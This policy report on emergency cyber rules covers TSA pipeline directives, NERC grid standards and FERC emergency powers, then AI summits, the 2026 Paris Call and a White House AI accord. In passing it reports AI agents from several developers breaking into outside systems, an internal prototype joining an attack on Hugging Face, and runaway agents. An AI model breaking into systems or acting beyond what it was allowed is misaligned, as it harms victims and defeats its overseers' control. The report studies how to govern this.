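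Each company chooses its own methods, TSA approves the company's plan, and inspectors then check whether the company follows it. Jason Christopher of Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, told SecurityWeek that the approach allowed for differences between companies' equipment and let companies use industry standards they already followed.

The flexibility also caused confusion. When TSA (2026) asked three pipeline companies about the work involved, they said that early submissions had often needed several revisions because it was unclear what TSA wanted and in how much detail. TSA resolved this by meeting with companies individually. That was feasible because the directive covered only about 100 companies, but an agency supervising thousands could not do the same.

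By January 2026, TSA had approved the plans of every affected operator. TSA estimates that each company spends about 800 hours a year keeping the documents up to date, or 20 weeks of one person's time, not including the security work itself. It first estimated 40 hours a year for one of these documents, which covers testing, but companies reported 160.

Approved plans are evidence that companies have promised suitable measures, and inspections can confirm that the measures exist, but neither shows how many attacks the directives prevented. The annual exercises that TSA requires are a better guide, because they test whether a company's staff can carry out the response plan.

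### Five years without a permanent rule

TSA began work on a permanent rule in 2022 and published a proposal on 7 November 2024, three and a half years after the attack. The proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, would cover 115 pipeline systems as well as railways, public transport and buses, for a total of 293 operators. TSA expected it to cost $2.14 billion over ten years. *Proposed cyber rule for pipeline, rail entities responds to industry concerns* (Livesay, 2024) reports TSA's surface policy chief as saying that companies' concerns about how the government would protect their sensitive information had influenced what the proposal would require them to submit.

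The rule was still not final in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service thought President Trump's order to reduce regulation might delay it or narrow its scope. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three rules, on identity cards, drones and the vetting of transport workers, that TSA planned to issue in the fiscal year ending that September.

Overlapping rules are another obstacle. A port terminal that also operates a pipeline could have to report the same incident under separate rules from TSA, CISA and the Coast Guard, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. Some companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation, told government auditors that their security staff spent up to half their time on compliance.

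TSA has meanwhile kept renewing the directives. Version 02F of the second directive took effect on 3 May 2025, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). TSA has used the same power on railways, and has issued more than twenty pipeline and railway directives since the first two for pipelines.

Renewing the directives repeatedly has let TSA correct mistakes quickly, and the 2022 rewrite would probably have taken years under the normal procedure. But pipeline companies have been subject to binding rules since 2021 without the formal right to comment that a permanent rule would have given them. A future administration could also end the protection just by letting the directives expire.

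### The power industry's urgent standard

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability rules for the power grids of the United States and much of Canada. In August 2003, when it was still a voluntary industry council, it approved Urgent Action Standard 1200, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission calls the first comprehensive cybersecurity standard for the electricity industry. NERC used a fast procedure, but companies still voted on the standard. NERC lists the voters' comments, the responses to them and a second ballot.

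The standard covered the control centres that direct power across the grid. Companies certified their own compliance. According to the trade magazine Control, the standard had no sanctions, and its definition of a critical asset left out industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as generators. These limits probably made the standard easier to adopt. But a careless company risked little by ignoring it, and a power station could comply while leaving its most important computers unprotected.

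NERC renewed the standard in 2004 and again in 2005. The *Urgent Action Cyber Security Standard Implementation Plan* for the 2005 renewal extended it to 13 August 2006 or until a permanent standard took effect, whichever came first. The temporary standard would therefore stay in force until the permanent one replaced it, provided that NERC finished the permanent standard on time.

NERC began work on the permanent standard in July 2003, before the urgent one was in place. It did not appoint a drafting team until June 2004, and the team then published three drafts in eight months, according to NERC (2005). In March 2006 voters approved eight standards, which covered control systems and replaced the urgent standard on 1 June. Much of the delay was therefore the year before drafting began, which NERC could have shortened by appointing the team earlier.

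On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Hackers had not caused it, but it persuaded Congress that voluntary reliability rules were inadequate. In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which allowed FERC to make such rules mandatory. FERC approved the eight cyber standards in January 2008, nearly four and a half years after the urgent standard. NERC set separate timetables for companies that had certified under the urgent standard and those starting afresh, so the earlier effort at least helped in planning the transition.

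| Date | Sector | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | Grid | NERC starts work on a permanent cyber standard |
| August 2003 | Grid | NERC approves the Urgent Action standard |
| 2004 and 2005 | Grid | NERC renews it twice |
| August 2005 | Grid | Congress authorises mandatory reliability standards |
| June 2006 | Grid | Eight permanent standards replace the urgent one |
| January 2008 | Grid | FERC makes the eight standards mandatory |
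| December 2015 | Grid | Congress creates emergency powers in section 215A |
| 8 May 2021 | Pipelines | Colonial announces its shutdown |
| 28 May 2021 | Pipelines | The first TSA directive takes effect |
| 19 July 2021 | Pipelines | TSA issues the second directive |
| 17 August 2021 | Pipelines | The review board ratifies the second directive |
| 21 July 2022 | Pipelines | TSA announces the rewritten second directive |
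| 7 November 2024 | Pipelines | TSA proposes a permanent rule |
| June 2026 | Pipelines | The permanent rule is still not final |

### Charges and fines

Section 215 requires NERC to divide its costs fairly among electricity users. NERC sends FERC a budget every year. Once FERC approves it, electricity suppliers pay in proportion to their customers' use and pass the charge on in bills. Each customer pays very little, and NERC gets a steady income without asking Congress for money or its members for donations. The Conficker volunteers and the OpenSSL maintainers had no comparable source of funding.

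This arrangement also gives NERC some independence from the companies it inspects. The charge is compulsory, so a power company that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold its share of the budget. INPO, the nuclear industry's institute, depends on dues that a utility could in theory stop paying, although its insurance makes that unattractive.

NERC and the regional bodies that work for it can fine a company that breaks a mandatory standard. FERC can review each fine and impose its own. In 2005 Congress set the maximum at $1 million per violation per day, and it has since risen with inflation. Because the maximum applies daily, the possible fine grows the longer a company leaves a violation uncorrected.

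FERC still updates the rules through the slow procedure. It recently approved 11 revised standards that let power companies run several virtual computers on one machine, and another that requires less critical sites to detect intruders and control remote users' passwords, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. The procedure is fast enough for gradual changes in technology but too slow to respond to an attack in progress.

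### Section 215A, step by step

In 2015, Congress created a separate power for attacks in progress. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act lets the government direct power companies during a "grid security emergency". According to Utility Dive, such an emergency can result from a physical attack, a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse or a geomagnetic storm, in which solar activity disturbs the Earth's magnetic field.

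1. The president declares the emergency by giving the energy secretary a written directive or determination that identifies it. The secretary cannot act under this section without one.
2. The secretary orders whatever measures he or she judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical parts of the grid. An order can go to NERC, its regional bodies or any owner, user or operator of those parts, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability of emergency orders*. It might require a company to connect a power station temporarily. The secretary can also give company staff temporary access to classified material, so that they can learn about the threat they have to stop.
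3. The order expires after 15 days at most. The secretary can reissue it for further periods of up to 15 days, but the president must confirm in writing each time that the emergency continues or that the measure is still needed.
4. Companies recover their costs. If FERC finds that a company spent substantial sums prudently and cannot recover them through its normal prices, it must create a way for the company to do so.

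The law also protects a company that has to break another federal electricity rule to obey an emergency order. Without this protection, a grid operator might have to consult its lawyers during an attack about which of two conflicting instructions to follow, because breaking either could bring a fine.

The Department of Energy (2018) published procedures for these orders in January 2018, more than two years after the law passed. No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work in practice. An exercise can test whether officials can reach grid operators within minutes, but it is a poor test of whether companies will accept FERC's view of which costs were prudent.

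### What an emergency standard needs

TSA already had the legal authority to issue an emergency standard in May 2021. NERC had no such authority in August 2003, so it could act quickly only by asking companies to cooperate. An agency that wanted to give AI developers similar orders would first need a law authorizing them. The authority must also suit the purpose. TSA's power can support detailed rules that last for years, whereas section 215A is for instructions that last for days, and neither could easily be used for the other purpose.

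Companies have to know whether a rule applies to them. TSA notified each pipeline operator it considered critical, based on factors such as how much fuel the operator carried and which other essential services depended on it. The United States has more than 2,200 pipeline operators, but the 100 that TSA concentrates on carry 85 per cent of the hazardous liquids and natural gas. A short list leaves small companies open to attack, but it lets an agency reach every company on it in days and deal with their problems individually.

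CISA took the opposite approach with its general rule on reporting cyber incidents, whose April 2024 draft would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors. Critics called it too broad. Congress had ordered the rule in 2022 and set a deadline of October 2025, but CISA sent the final version for White House review only on 1 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The comparison with TSA is not entirely fair because CISA's rule had to go through the normal procedure, but the rule's breadth gave many more organisations a reason to object.

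An expiry date forces officials to decide whether a rule is still worth having, but it is a weak limit if the same official can renew the rule indefinitely. The Department of Energy's use of an older power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, illustrates this. The section dates from 1935 and lets the department order almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The department does not need a declaration from the president, and an order can last up to 90 days. When the Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close in May 2025, the department ordered it to stay open and then extended the order. An opinion article in Utility Dive objects that no body responsible for the grid's reliability had asked for the extension and that an emergency power was becoming long-term policy.

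The Department of Energy's defence is that the emergency has lasted. In December 2025 it found a shortage of electricity and generating capacity in parts of the Midwest and issued an order concerning another plant, Schahfer in Indiana. It answered objections to that order in June 2026 in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026). A lasting shortage can justify more than one renewal, but the longer it lasts, the more time officials have to use the normal procedure. Section 215A handles this better because the president has to sign a new statement every 15 days, so an order can't stay in place through inattention.

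Rules written in weeks will contain errors, so officials need a quick way to correct them. TSA could do this at each annual renewal, and it learned what to change from the companies' complaints. NERC made smaller changes in its 2004 and 2005 renewals, and the gap over industrial control systems remained until the permanent standards arrived. Renewing a rule improves it only if someone asks the people who have to follow it what has gone wrong.

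Cost recovery matters most when an order makes a company do something that benefits others. TSA offered pipeline companies no compensation, which is defensible because they were mainly protecting their own business. The Campbell plant is a harder case. State and federal regulators had already decided that neither its owner's customers nor the region's grid needed it, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, a 2026 article in the *Michigan Law Review*. Keeping it open has caused losses. Several courts and agencies are now considering whether the owner's customers or everyone in the region should bear them, and whether anyone should have incurred them.

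## International AI summits, from Bletchley to the Paris Call of November 2026

The TSA could order pipeline companies to report attacks because Congress had passed a law allowing it. No international body can give AI developers such orders, so governments have invited them to summits and asked for promises. Four large AI summits took place between November 2023 and February 2026. Discussions then spread to other venues, including the G7, the United Nations Security Council and a meeting in Paris that ended in the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

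### Four summits

| Summit | Who took part | Who held back | Most durable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 29 governments, including the US and China | No major AI power | Government institutes that test AI models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments, and 16 companies that made pledges | China, from the ministers' statement | Companies' promises to publish safety policies |
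| Paris, February 2025 | People from more than 100 countries | The US and the UK | Current AI, a fund for AI that serves the public |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Dozens of governments and the leading developers | No major AI power | Companies' promises to share usage data and test models in more languages |

The British government called the Bletchley meeting a year after the release of ChatGPT. It kept the meeting small, with executives from only a handful of AI companies, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Summit*. The declaration warned of serious harm from the most capable models but imposed no requirements. More usefully, alongside the declaration, Britain turned a taskforce set up earlier that year into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and the United States announced its own institute. Several leading developers also agreed to let governments test new models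 before release.

In Seoul, 16 companies promised to decide in advance what level of risk from a model would be intolerable. They also promised to explain how they would keep risks below that level, not to develop or release a model if they could not do so, and to publish their policies before the next summit. The signatories included OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, TVC News reported. Four more companies joined later.

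Governments had planned to agree on international risk thresholds at the Paris summit of 2025, but its focus shifted. President Macron opened it by promoting €109 billion of investment in French AI and promising to cut red tape for data centres, according to Swissinfo's *Macron pede “reação” europeia na cúpula sobre IA de Paris*. About 1,500 guests attended. *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), published by the Élysée, the French president's office, covered much more than safety. China was among the 58 countries that signed it, but the United States and Britain refused, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. Vice-President J.D. Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the text said too little about national security. Hugging Face was the only AI company on the Élysée's list of signatories. Anthropic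 called the summit a "missed opportunity".

The large powers reached agreement again at the New Delhi summit, mostly because it required little of them. India had organised the summit around seven themes called chakras. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a research and campaign group, titled its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). Switzerland, the next host, has said it wants to return to governance at the 2027 summit.

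### Who kept the Seoul commitments

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to produce a document by a deadline, so outsiders could check at least part of what they had promised. In 2025 METR, one of the organisations that later examined the Hugging Face attack, counted 12 companies with published safety policies, all of them among the 20 that had signed by then. The French developer Mistral was one of the eight signatories not on METR's list.

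METR counted a company if it had published a policy for evaluating and managing severe risks from its most capable models. This method is easy to repeat, but it cannot show whether a company's thresholds are strict enough or whether its staff follow the policy. The count also overstates the Seoul summit's effect, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their policies in 2023.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the 12, and agents from all four broke into outside systems in 2026. So a company could publish the policy it had promised and still lose control of an agent in a test. The policies may have prevented worse incidents, but nobody can count those. Critics can use the policies to compare a company's conduct with its stated rules, which a declaration of shared values does not allow.

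### More venues in 2026

On 17 June 2026 Macron hosted G7 leaders and AI executives for lunch at Évian, in the French Alps. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Meta's chief AI officer and the heads of five smaller developers: Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. One participant told the Associated Press (2026) that the consensus was "we need something". According to Newsday (2026), Altman wanted an "international forum" where countries could agree on rules, and said that safety should not be left to technology companies.

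But the US government had just stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, so the leaders also discussed how "trusted partners" might get access to the most advanced models, as Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported. European governments wanted the American developers to be more careful but also wanted to use their products, which probably made it harder to press the developers for strict rules.

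The summer's incidents led to more invitations. In September King Charles held a meeting on AI at Dumfries House, his charity's headquarters in Scotland. A monarch can bring rivals together without seeming to favour one of them, but he cannot make policy or require anyone to report back.

On 22 September the Dutch government published a statement in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier models. They wanted mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.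 The statement was more demanding than any of the four summit declarations, but the two countries with the most advanced developers had not agreed to it.

The Security Council met the next day at the request of France, which then held its presidency. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explains in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he called the session because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused serious incidents even though both companies had promised to secure them better. Altman spoke in New York, while Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, joined by video. Delangue could describe what help his company had lacked when it was attacked.

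The United States opposed a global regulator, and China asked for emergency response mechanisms. The two governments could still agree on some measures, such as a shared telephone line or warning format, that would not give a regulator power over their companies. Unlike the G7 or a summit, the Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution. Barrot called the session the first step in a regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible.

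Pax Silica, a US-led partnership formed in December 2025, also issued a declaration on AI supply chains in November. It covers chips and the materials and energy they require. This brings in countries whose factories AI developers depend on, but those countries cannot see what happens inside a developer's test environment.

### The Paris Call: who attended and who signed

On 9 November Macron convened about fifty people, some in Paris and others by video. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of eight states besides France: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, as did representatives of the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Seven AI companies attended: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Microsoft,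 Mistral, OpenAI and Sakana AI. Researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, and civil-society groups also took part.

Official lists of signatories conflict. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch list consists of France and the eight states that attended, so somebody may have copied the attendance list by mistake. Japan, at least, had not signed by 10 November, when its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the government was still considering its response, according to ASCII.jp. Six is therefore the safer number, although the Call remains open to new signatories.

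The Canadian list of signatories has ten companies: the seven that the Élysée named as participants, plus Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations also supported the text, including Bengio's LawZero. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, pointed out that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign. Google and Meta had been two of the largest developers to sign at the earlier summit in Seoul.

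Short notice may explain some of the missing signatures. France told Tokyo about the meeting only late in the previous week, according to Jiji Press's *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け*. Leaders can join a video call within days, but ministries usually need longer to clear a text that touches on liability and national security. Governments also differed on policy. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, argued that countries could supervise AI in different ways, and she wants to host a summit herself. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the help of the AI Security Institute and planned to raise AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews (2026). The United States already had its own voluntary accord with AI companies.

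No EU official was on the Élysée's list of participants, although the president of the European Commission had signed the call for mandatory testing in September. This was a major gap because the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine those that don't comply. Without the Commission, the participants could easily design a second reporting system that collects the same facts in another form, as US agencies did with port terminals and pipelines.

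### What the signatories promised

The Call contains three groups of commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and warnings. Some bind the signatories to act, at least politically, while others only acknowledge a problem.

Governments, developers and researchers promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, which could also hold test methods and risk assessments. Outsiders could then see whether two institutes that tested the same model in the same way got the same result. But the Call provides no money for the repository and does not name anyone to run it.

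Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, but to support evaluation by qualified outsiders only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. A company that already admits evaluators for a week before each release could therefore claim to comply without changing anything. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* describes the underlying dispute between researchers, who want deep access because they cannot audit a system rigorously without it, and companies, which object that too much openness would expose trade secrets and weaknesses.

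The Call's most specific promise is to have a means of restricting, pausing or shutting down models, including during training and internal use. The coverage of internal use fits the events of 2026, because the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. The promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes other people's copies of the open-weight models that Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish. The signatories acknowledged the danger of abliteration, which means editing an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they did not agree on a remedy. The Call also lets each developer decide when to shut a model down, since no international authority can order a developer to do so.

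The signatories promised to work on rapid alerts and to classify incidents in the same way. They saw value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents", a term the US agencies had defined in their guidance three weeks earlier. Adopting that definition would save months of negotiation. But the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help, so the Call does not yet name a contact for a company in Hugging Face's position. Governments made a firmer promise to give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting serious risks without fear of retaliation.

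The commitment on liability is weaker. Governments recognised that their laws should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They did not say who that should be, or promise a law. The Paris Call therefore does not change the legal claims available to a hospital harmed by a foreign developer's agent.

Developers and governments also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities had set or recognised. That could mean a lot in a country with such standards, but elsewhere companies have nothing to comply with until the authorities write some. The official texts differ slightly on the related issue of verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out.

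The Call has no timetable and no sanctions. ABC Color reported that the French presidency described it as the first declaration to gather companies' commitments to an international, coordinated response to the risks of advanced models. This somewhat overstates its novelty, because the Seoul commitments, which the Call cites, also came from companies in several countries. A shared text for governments and companies is still useful because each side can publicly criticize the other for not doing its part.

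### More than declarations?

CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* doubted that it would have much effect without the United States and China, and noted that nobody had explained how to enforce it. Critics have good reason for suspicion, because governments postponed risk thresholds from the Seoul summit to the Paris summit and then dropped them, and the Paris Call doesn't set any either.

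The Bletchley summit helped to create the British and American institutes, which jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in 2024. The British institute's August 2026 report on unauthorised actions by agents gave the public evidence that did not come from the developers. After the Seoul summit, governments built a network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call relies on this network to make test results comparable.

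The summits deserve only part of the credit for the AI safety institutes. The British taskforce had £100 million before Bletchley, and its staff could have started testing models without a summit. The summit gave the government a deadline for having something to announce and made it awkward for the developers who attended to refuse access to their models. A government without money or staff ready would have gained much less from it. The institutes have also depended on domestic politics. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities.

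An institute that receives a model a few weeks before launch can find dangerous abilities before the model reaches customers, but that is too late to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face. To prevent one, the institute would need to inspect how developers isolate their tests, which is closer to what INPO does at nuclear plants. Developers can refuse, because their cooperation is voluntary in most countries.

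Macron treats the Call as a step towards law. He told *Les Echos* that France would push for European regulation and that "we are creating the beginning of frontier AI regulation", according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). Asilomar shows that a voluntary text can quickly become binding when a funder or regulator is ready to adopt it. The European Commission could most easily do this for the Paris Call, but it did not attend the meeting.

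The signatories of the Paris Call could have set deadlines even without a law. Companies came to Paris in February 2025 knowing that journalists and researchers would ask for the policies they had promised in Seoul. The Paris Call sets no dates for the repository or the incident classification, so nobody can say that a signatory is late with either. The Swiss summit in 2027 would be a reasonable deadline for both, and Burnham could ask for a first report at the G20 the same year.

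## The White House accord and AI task force, 2026

The US government signed neither September's call for mandatory testing nor the Paris Call. It had been building its own arrangement since June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. By December the arrangement included a one-page accord with six companies, a task force and a short list of deadlines.

### The June order and its opt-in tests

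In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws, and let only a small group of partners use it. The warning alarmed officials, who drafted an executive order on AI security. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May but abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

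The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to prepare a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models to designate as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it before release, and help choose the trusted partners who would get it early. The order also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Trump expressly ruled out any licence or prior approval for new models.

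Developers would give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to trusted partners. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could comply by giving access two days before that release. The provision also covers only models that a developer plans to release. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so this part of the framework would not have given the government access to it.

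Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). Within weeks, the government went beyond voluntary cooperation. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models with foreign nationals, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both. The American Conservative attributed the decision to the State Department, but Commerce normally handles export controls on commercial technology. The White House also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Both companies complained that the reviews were inconsistent and hoped the framework would make them more predictable, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026).

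The Office of the National Cyber Director invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to review a draft of the framework on 4 August, three days after the 60 days ran out. By then, the White House had not published how companies would submit models, how officials would test them or what would follow a bad result, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on them, but that reason does not apply to the procedure.

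Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had a similar plan. In September Trump chose a much lighter approach.

### Four promises on one page

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text.

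The first is a set of internal controls. During training and deployment, companies will monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They also promise that no model will break into computer systems or use them "in unintended ways". This is the only part of the accord in which companies promise a result. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers against its developer's wishes, the developer has broken its promise, however good its procedures were.

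The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix known problems. The team is of little use if executives can ignore it. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The fourth layer partly addresses this problem with an independent board committee, which will receive reports from the company's safety teams and auditors and make sure that somebody acts on them.

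The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide what the auditor sees. OpenAI had already limited an outside review in this way when it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only one week of the July incident.

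The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but said they would carry out the steps regardless.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, those who attended the meeting but did not sign included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. It is unclear whether the White House asked them to sign.

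Microsoft and Amazon are the most important companies that did not sign, because they run the two largest cloud businesses and have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Google was the only large cloud provider to sign, and it signed as a developer. No investment firm, insurer or operator of critical infrastructure signed. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call.

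### What "voluntary" means in law

No agency can punish a company just for ignoring the accord. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding" but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that broke it would be embarrassed and might lose the White House's goodwill. That could hurt a developer whose exports the government can block, as Anthropic found in June.

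Laws unrelated to AI can also make a public promise enforceable. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids companies to deceive consumers. When leading developers made safety promises to the Biden White House in 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) that the FTC could enforce them. The same argument applies to the accord. If a developer promised outside audits and none took place, it would be deceiving any customer who chose its model because of that promise.

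The FTC would have the best chance against a false statement of fact. If a company announced that it had hired an auditor, the FTC could demand the contract. It would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the accord's word, because nobody has defined the term. The FTC also cannot usually fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order against the company, and can then seek fines if the company violates it.

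The FTC may be reluctant to bring such a case. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, after the White House told it to review orders that burden AI innovation, according to Mintz (2026). JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* explains that the agency now wants concrete evidence of unfair or deceptive conduct and will not act on speculative harm. A missing auditor would provide that evidence, but weak controls might not until they failed.

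Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia have publicly traded shares. If one of them knowingly made a false statement about its audits and this affected the share price, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could take action and shareholders could sue. But a company that meant to keep a promise and failed has not committed fraud, and courts often dismiss words like "robust" as ordinary corporate optimism. Companies can also protect themselves by warning investors about risks. According to Basu's article, Anthropic told investors in a leaked prospectus for a share sale that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Those investors could hardly claim later that the company had hidden the danger.

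Neither law would do much for a company like Hugging Face, which was attacked but had not relied on a promise as a customer or shareholder. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main computer-crime statute requires intent, so it works much better against a criminal with an AI tool than against a developer whose agent acted without instructions.

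### The task force and its charter

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.

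Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, he expects rules for AI to emerge from dialogue and gave finance as a model, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked with the industry to develop ways of measuring risk. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because banks hold that dialogue with regulators that can fine them.

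The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it would leave risk management mainly to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. But members will consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

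Members have 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. If the period began with the charter on 15 October, as Ekonomist reported, the report is due on 12 February 2027, 12 days after the accord's last deadline. The report could therefore record which companies had met the accord's deadlines. The administration can extend the task force's work or transfer it to an agency.

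The task force also divided up its work at the first meeting. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on putting the accord into practice, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Unlike the AI summits, the accord now has named officials responsible for following it up. They have no power to compel a company, and Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

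According to one report, TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, the task force told companies on 10 October to report runaway agents immediately or face the consequences. This is doubtful because the task force had not yet held its first meeting, and in November it was still discussing how developers should report.

At that later meeting, on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. CNA reported that members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure operators to report attacks and security flaws without fear of legal consequences. The government needs both kinds of report because the developer and the victim may each see only part of an incident, as they did in July.

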